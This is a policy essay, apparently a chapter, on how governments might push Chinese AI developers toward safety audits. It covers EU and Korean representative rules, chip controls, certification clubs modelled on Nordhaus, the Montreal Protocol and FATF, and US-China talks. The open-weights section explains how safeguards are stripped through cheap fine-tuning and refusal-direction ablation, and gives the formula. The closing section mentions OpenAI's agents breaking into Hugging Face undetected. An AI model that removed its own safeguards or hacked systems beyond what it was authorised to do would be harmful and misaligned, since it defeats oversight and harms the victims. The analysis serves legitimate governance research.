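China has a voluntary regime too. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close links to the government. They promised to red-team their models and disclose more about them, set up safety teams, and protect data and infrastructure. Two of the best-known companies that had not signed the Seoul commitments thus made somewhat similar promises at home seven months later, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks stay too high.

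There is little public evidence on whether the signatories have complied. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better with the filters on its hosted service, which people who download the weights do not get. CAISI's tests of Chinese models point to weak safeguards, though the companies had promised to test their models, not that the models would meet any particular standard.

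### Market access and the local representative

Four groups outside China could put pressure on a Chinese developer.

| Who must act | What they can withhold | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Market regulators | Permission to sell or publish a model | Direct downloads; the open-source exception |
| Hosting platforms and cloud companies | Easy downloads and rented computing power | Chinese platforms, file-sharing, the user's own computers |
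| Businesses that deploy the model | Fees and reputation | Free weights; models adapted from the original under a new name |
| Governments and companies that control advanced chips | Computing power for the next model | Smuggling, foreign data centres, Chinese chips |

The European Union has the most developed market rule. Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the Union to appoint a representative in the Union before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

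Article 54 exempts free and open-source models from the requirement to appoint a representative, unless they pose a systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer of a similar open model today would not need a representative unless the Commission individually designated the model as a systemic risk. A model would lose the exemption if its licence required the largest users to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does.

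A developer might also try to avoid the Act by stating that nobody may use its model in Europe. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, with the provider's duties. The regulator can then enforce those duties against the company, but the company doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

Two privacy disputes show how a Chinese developer may respond when it risks losing a market. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator. It appointed a local representative, admitted it had not fully considered Korean law, and suspended new downloads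 of its app in February. It changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. People in both countries could still download the model weights throughout the disputes.

South Korea's requirements for foreign companies now extend beyond privacy. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic agent. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so the prospect of losing customers will probably matter more to a developer than the fine.

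### Hosts, business users and chips

Most people who want a Chinese model get it through a company subject to American or European law. Hugging Face is American, and Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 on their clouds within two weeks of its release. A government could require such companies to refuse to host any model above a certain capability level unless its developer had published an outside assessment.

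This would work best on the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, or 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Users can compress the model to half that size, but it still needs seven chips. Many users would rent these from a cloud company, which could ask what they are running. Small models fit on a laptop, and users who can't find one on Hugging Face can turn to ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent, or to file-sharing networks.

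Business users can refuse an unassessed model whatever its source. A bank regulator could tell banks to do so, much as the House chairs would have federal contractors drop Chinese models. A publisher of free weights would lose little, except perhaps future customers for its paid services. Banks would also find it hard to tell which models their suppliers use. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face in the first eight months of 2026, 49.3% were adaptations of Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023. Ma (2026) reported these figures from a Korean think tank in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A buyer of one of these adaptations might think of it as Korean.

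Advanced chips are harder to replace. American companies design most of the best ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. But those restrictions depend on the buyer's location, not its safety practices, so a Chinese developer would gain no chips by accepting an audit. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a conditional offer, because it linked many countries' access to chips to security standards for data centres. The Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commerce Department also warned companies about the possible consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. He could also have asked for access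 to the buyers' models.

Chip controls can be evaded. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, and their own chips are improving. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese hardware. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and has an interest in promoting Chinese technology, but if the report is right, withholding foreign chips would slow Chinese developers without stopping them. Once a model is public, chip controls can only limit how many copies people can run.

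### Certifying countries instead of companies

All these measures share a weakness, since a developer shut out of one country can sell in another. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries close this gap together by creating an International AI Organization. It would certify countries whose regulation of AI meets a minimum standard, and leave the companies to national regulators.

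Suppose Japan, the EU and the United States were members. Each would license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. A developer in an uncertified country would then lose customers because of its government's failure, so it would have a reason to lobby for better regulation.

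This design avoids an objection that defeats most other schemes, which is that a Chinese developer would have to open its records to an American inspector. Its own government would inspect it instead, and the organisation would check only whether the Chinese regulator had adequate rules and applied them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already monitor countries in this way, and sometimes check enforcement too.

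Trager and colleagues would also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Normally each country hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing an outsider, but under this rule members would punish outsiders by default. However, if one large market left, other members could follow one after another.

Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests starting with a few major countries, though it is not obvious which would qualify. China already registers AI services before the public can use them, while the United States has no federal law requiring assurance from frontier developers. A strict certifier might fail both countries for different reasons.

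The members would also need to agree on a standard, and they are far from agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of them address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover by a numerical threshold on a property of the model itself. Singapore defines them by the type of content they produce. A certifier could not easily tell whether two such sets of rules were equally strict.

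### How large a penalty would it take?

The economist William Nordhaus modeled a similar problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join under four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%, assuming each region did whatever was best for its own economy.

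| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that stay out | Yearly gain | Yearly cost of distorted trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 15 | – | – |
| $25 | 1% | 6 | $34 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $50 | 6% | 2 | $228 billion | $0.7 billion |

Without a tariff, no region joins. A small tariff brings in most regions because it applies to everything they export. But the club's target carbon price must not be too high. At $100 per ton, some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target, because so many regions would rather pay the tariff than join.

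The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that licensing and auditing its AI developers would cost a country $8 billion a year, and that it exports $400 billion of goods a year to club members. A 3% tariff on those goods would cost it up to $12 billion, so it would join. If half of those exports went to countries outside the club, the tariff would cost it at most $6 billion, and it would stay out. The club therefore needs enough large markets at the start to make staying out cost more than joining.

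A general tariff is easier to administer than the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose. Customs officers need not work out whether a shipment of toys involved an uncertified AI model, because the tariff applies to all toys from that country. But it is less targeted, since it punishes the toymaker for what an AI company does.

Nordhaus assumes that countries will first amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. This is a big assumption for climate policy and an even bigger one for AI, because the most important outsider would be one of the world's biggest exporters. He also notes that his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which could make coalitions less stable. Some AI risks may have such a threshold, since one developer's accident could do enormous damage however careful the others were.

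### The Montreal Protocol and the Financial Action Task Force

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for trade limits that worked. Its members stopped importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid the restrictions by showing that they complied with the rules. Every country eventually joined, though the trade limits were not the only reason. Barrett argued that industrial countries had strong reasons to ban the chemicals regardless. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for substitutes.

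The treaty also required members to consider restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided that this was not feasible, because inspectors could not detect the chemicals in the finished product. A ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would face the same difficulty. A ban on uncertified AI services and on products that contain uncertified models would be easier to enforce.

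The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but it publishes two lists of countries that fall short. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) explains that countries on the first, which outsiders call the "grey list", have committed to fix their weaknesses within an agreed time and accept closer monitoring. The second, the blacklist, covers the most serious cases. Banks do much of the enforcing by examining payments from listed countries more carefully or refusing them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

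Blacklisting has led at least one large country to change its laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put Russia on an earlier blacklist in 2000. Russia passed a money-laundering law the next year, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. But Russia wanted closer ties with Western banks at the time, and China probably doesn't want American approval of its AI regulation as much as Russia wanted those ties.

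| Condition | Montreal Protocol | FATF | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members control something outsiders need | Yes: the chemicals and large export markets | Yes: access to major banks | Partly: chips and markets, but not published weights |
| Members agree on a standard | Yes: named chemicals and end dates | Yes: common recommendations | No |
| Outsiders' breaches are visible | Mostly: few producers, and customs can test goods | Partly: assessors review laws and results | Partly: released models are testable, internal ones are not |
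| Poorer countries get help | A fund and extra time | Training and advice | Only in proposals |

AI is like the chemicals covered by the ozone treaty in one useful way: a small number of companies make the dangerous product, and even fewer make its most important input. A scheme modelled on FATF seems easier to start than one modelled on the ozone treaty, because a few governments could publish a list of countries with inadequate oversight and let banks, insurers and cloud companies react. But the scheme is weak because a developer's users may not need any of those companies.

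### Why open weights are the hardest case

A company cannot recall model weights it has published, and anyone with a copy can keep running the model even if the company closes. The company doesn't know who the model's users are, and they never need to contact it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. One way is to train the model a little further on examples of it answering dangerous questions. Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a Llama 2 model in 2023 for less than $200. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a method that needs no further training. They compared a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference between the two gives a direction that corresponds to refusing. If *x* is the model's activity and *r* is that direction scaled to length 1, replacing *x* with *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r* removes the part of *x* that lies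 along *r*, and the model mostly stops refusing. The method worked on all 13 models they tried.

A developer can make a published model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, since users cannot unlock knowledge the model never had. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 with information about biological threats. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, but could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. This approach is less promising for hacking, because repairing software takes largely the same skills as attacking it. It also depends on the developer acting before publication.

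Chinese open-weight models are very widely used. Lambert and Brand (2026) find in *The ATOM Report* that they overtook American ones in summer 2025 and then widened their lead. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from its platform over the past year. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had about 2.05 billion downloads there from January to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (CCPIT, *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, 2026). Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models that others have derived from Qwen (Fortune, 2026).

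Download counts are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and these are far too weak to plan a cyberattack. An automated system may also download the same model thousands of times.

Usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, show a similar pattern. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens there in the week of 5–11 October, compared with 19 trillion for American models. By the week of 9–15 November the Chinese figure had reached 119.1 trillion, according to People's Daily. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. The same article puts use within China at over 500 trillion tokens a day, about 30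 times the daily OpenRouter figure. OpenRouter also probably attracts developers who compare prices, and its numbers exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

CAISI estimates that the best of these models were six to eight months behind the leading closed ones in mid-2026. Moonshot AI has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model by parameter count, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Brundage and colleagues count any general-purpose model within a year of the state of the art as frontier AI, so their minimum level of auditing would apply to models six to eight months behind.

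At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the leader can. Although that gap is large at any one moment, people will be able to download something like today's best closed model, without its safeguards, in about eight months. Restrictions on a closed model therefore give defenders time to repair software or screen orders for dangerous DNA. Governments that want more than a delay have to influence the next model before its developer publishes it. Even an assessment that comes out before the weights, as Kimi K3's did, is useful only if somebody can still postpone the release.

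### Retaliation, research and verification

China can answer trade measures with its own. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then suspended them weeks later as part of a truce with the United States. A club that threatened Chinese exports over AI safety could expect similar retaliation. In the example above, an outsider that put a 3% tariff on $300 billion of imports from the club would cost its members up to $9 billion, and some would then question whether membership was worth it.

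Restrictions on open weights would also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Lambert and Brand describe open models as the foundation of an ecosystem crucial to researchers and entrepreneurs. Safety researchers also need them to study how models work internally. Singapore's national AI programme built Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages, on Qwen. Poorer countries have even fewer alternatives, since they may be unable to afford American services and could not train a comparable model. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would spare most of these users, because the most popular models are small. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor companies on behalf of countries that lack a capable regulator, which would at least make certification affordable.

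Verification is the hardest objection to answer. A government that wanted a certificate but not the restrictions could pass a good law and ignore it, or enforce it on everyone except its most advanced developer. Trager and colleagues would judge countries partly by results, as FATF does, and would require data centres to account for their chips and report large training runs. They also propose a registry of individually numbered specialised AI chips. That would help with imported chips, but a country that makes its own could leave some off the registry. Rival states would probably want AAL-4 audits, which may not be ready until late 2027.

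Trager and colleagues warn that countries might use the certifying organisation to learn about their rivals' technology, and that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on civil aviation or nuclear power. Their framework also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid certification of a sensitive project by moving it under military authority.

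### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun with much less than certification. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical apart from the name they use for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

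Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen a week later. Such an exchange could be a first step towards the shared standard that certification would need. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

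The incident channel might have been useful in July if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Washington also could not have warned anyone while the July attack was happening, because OpenAI itself did not know about it until Hugging Face told it. For the channel to work, both countries would have to require all their developers, including those outside any voluntary regime, to detect such incidents and report them quickly.
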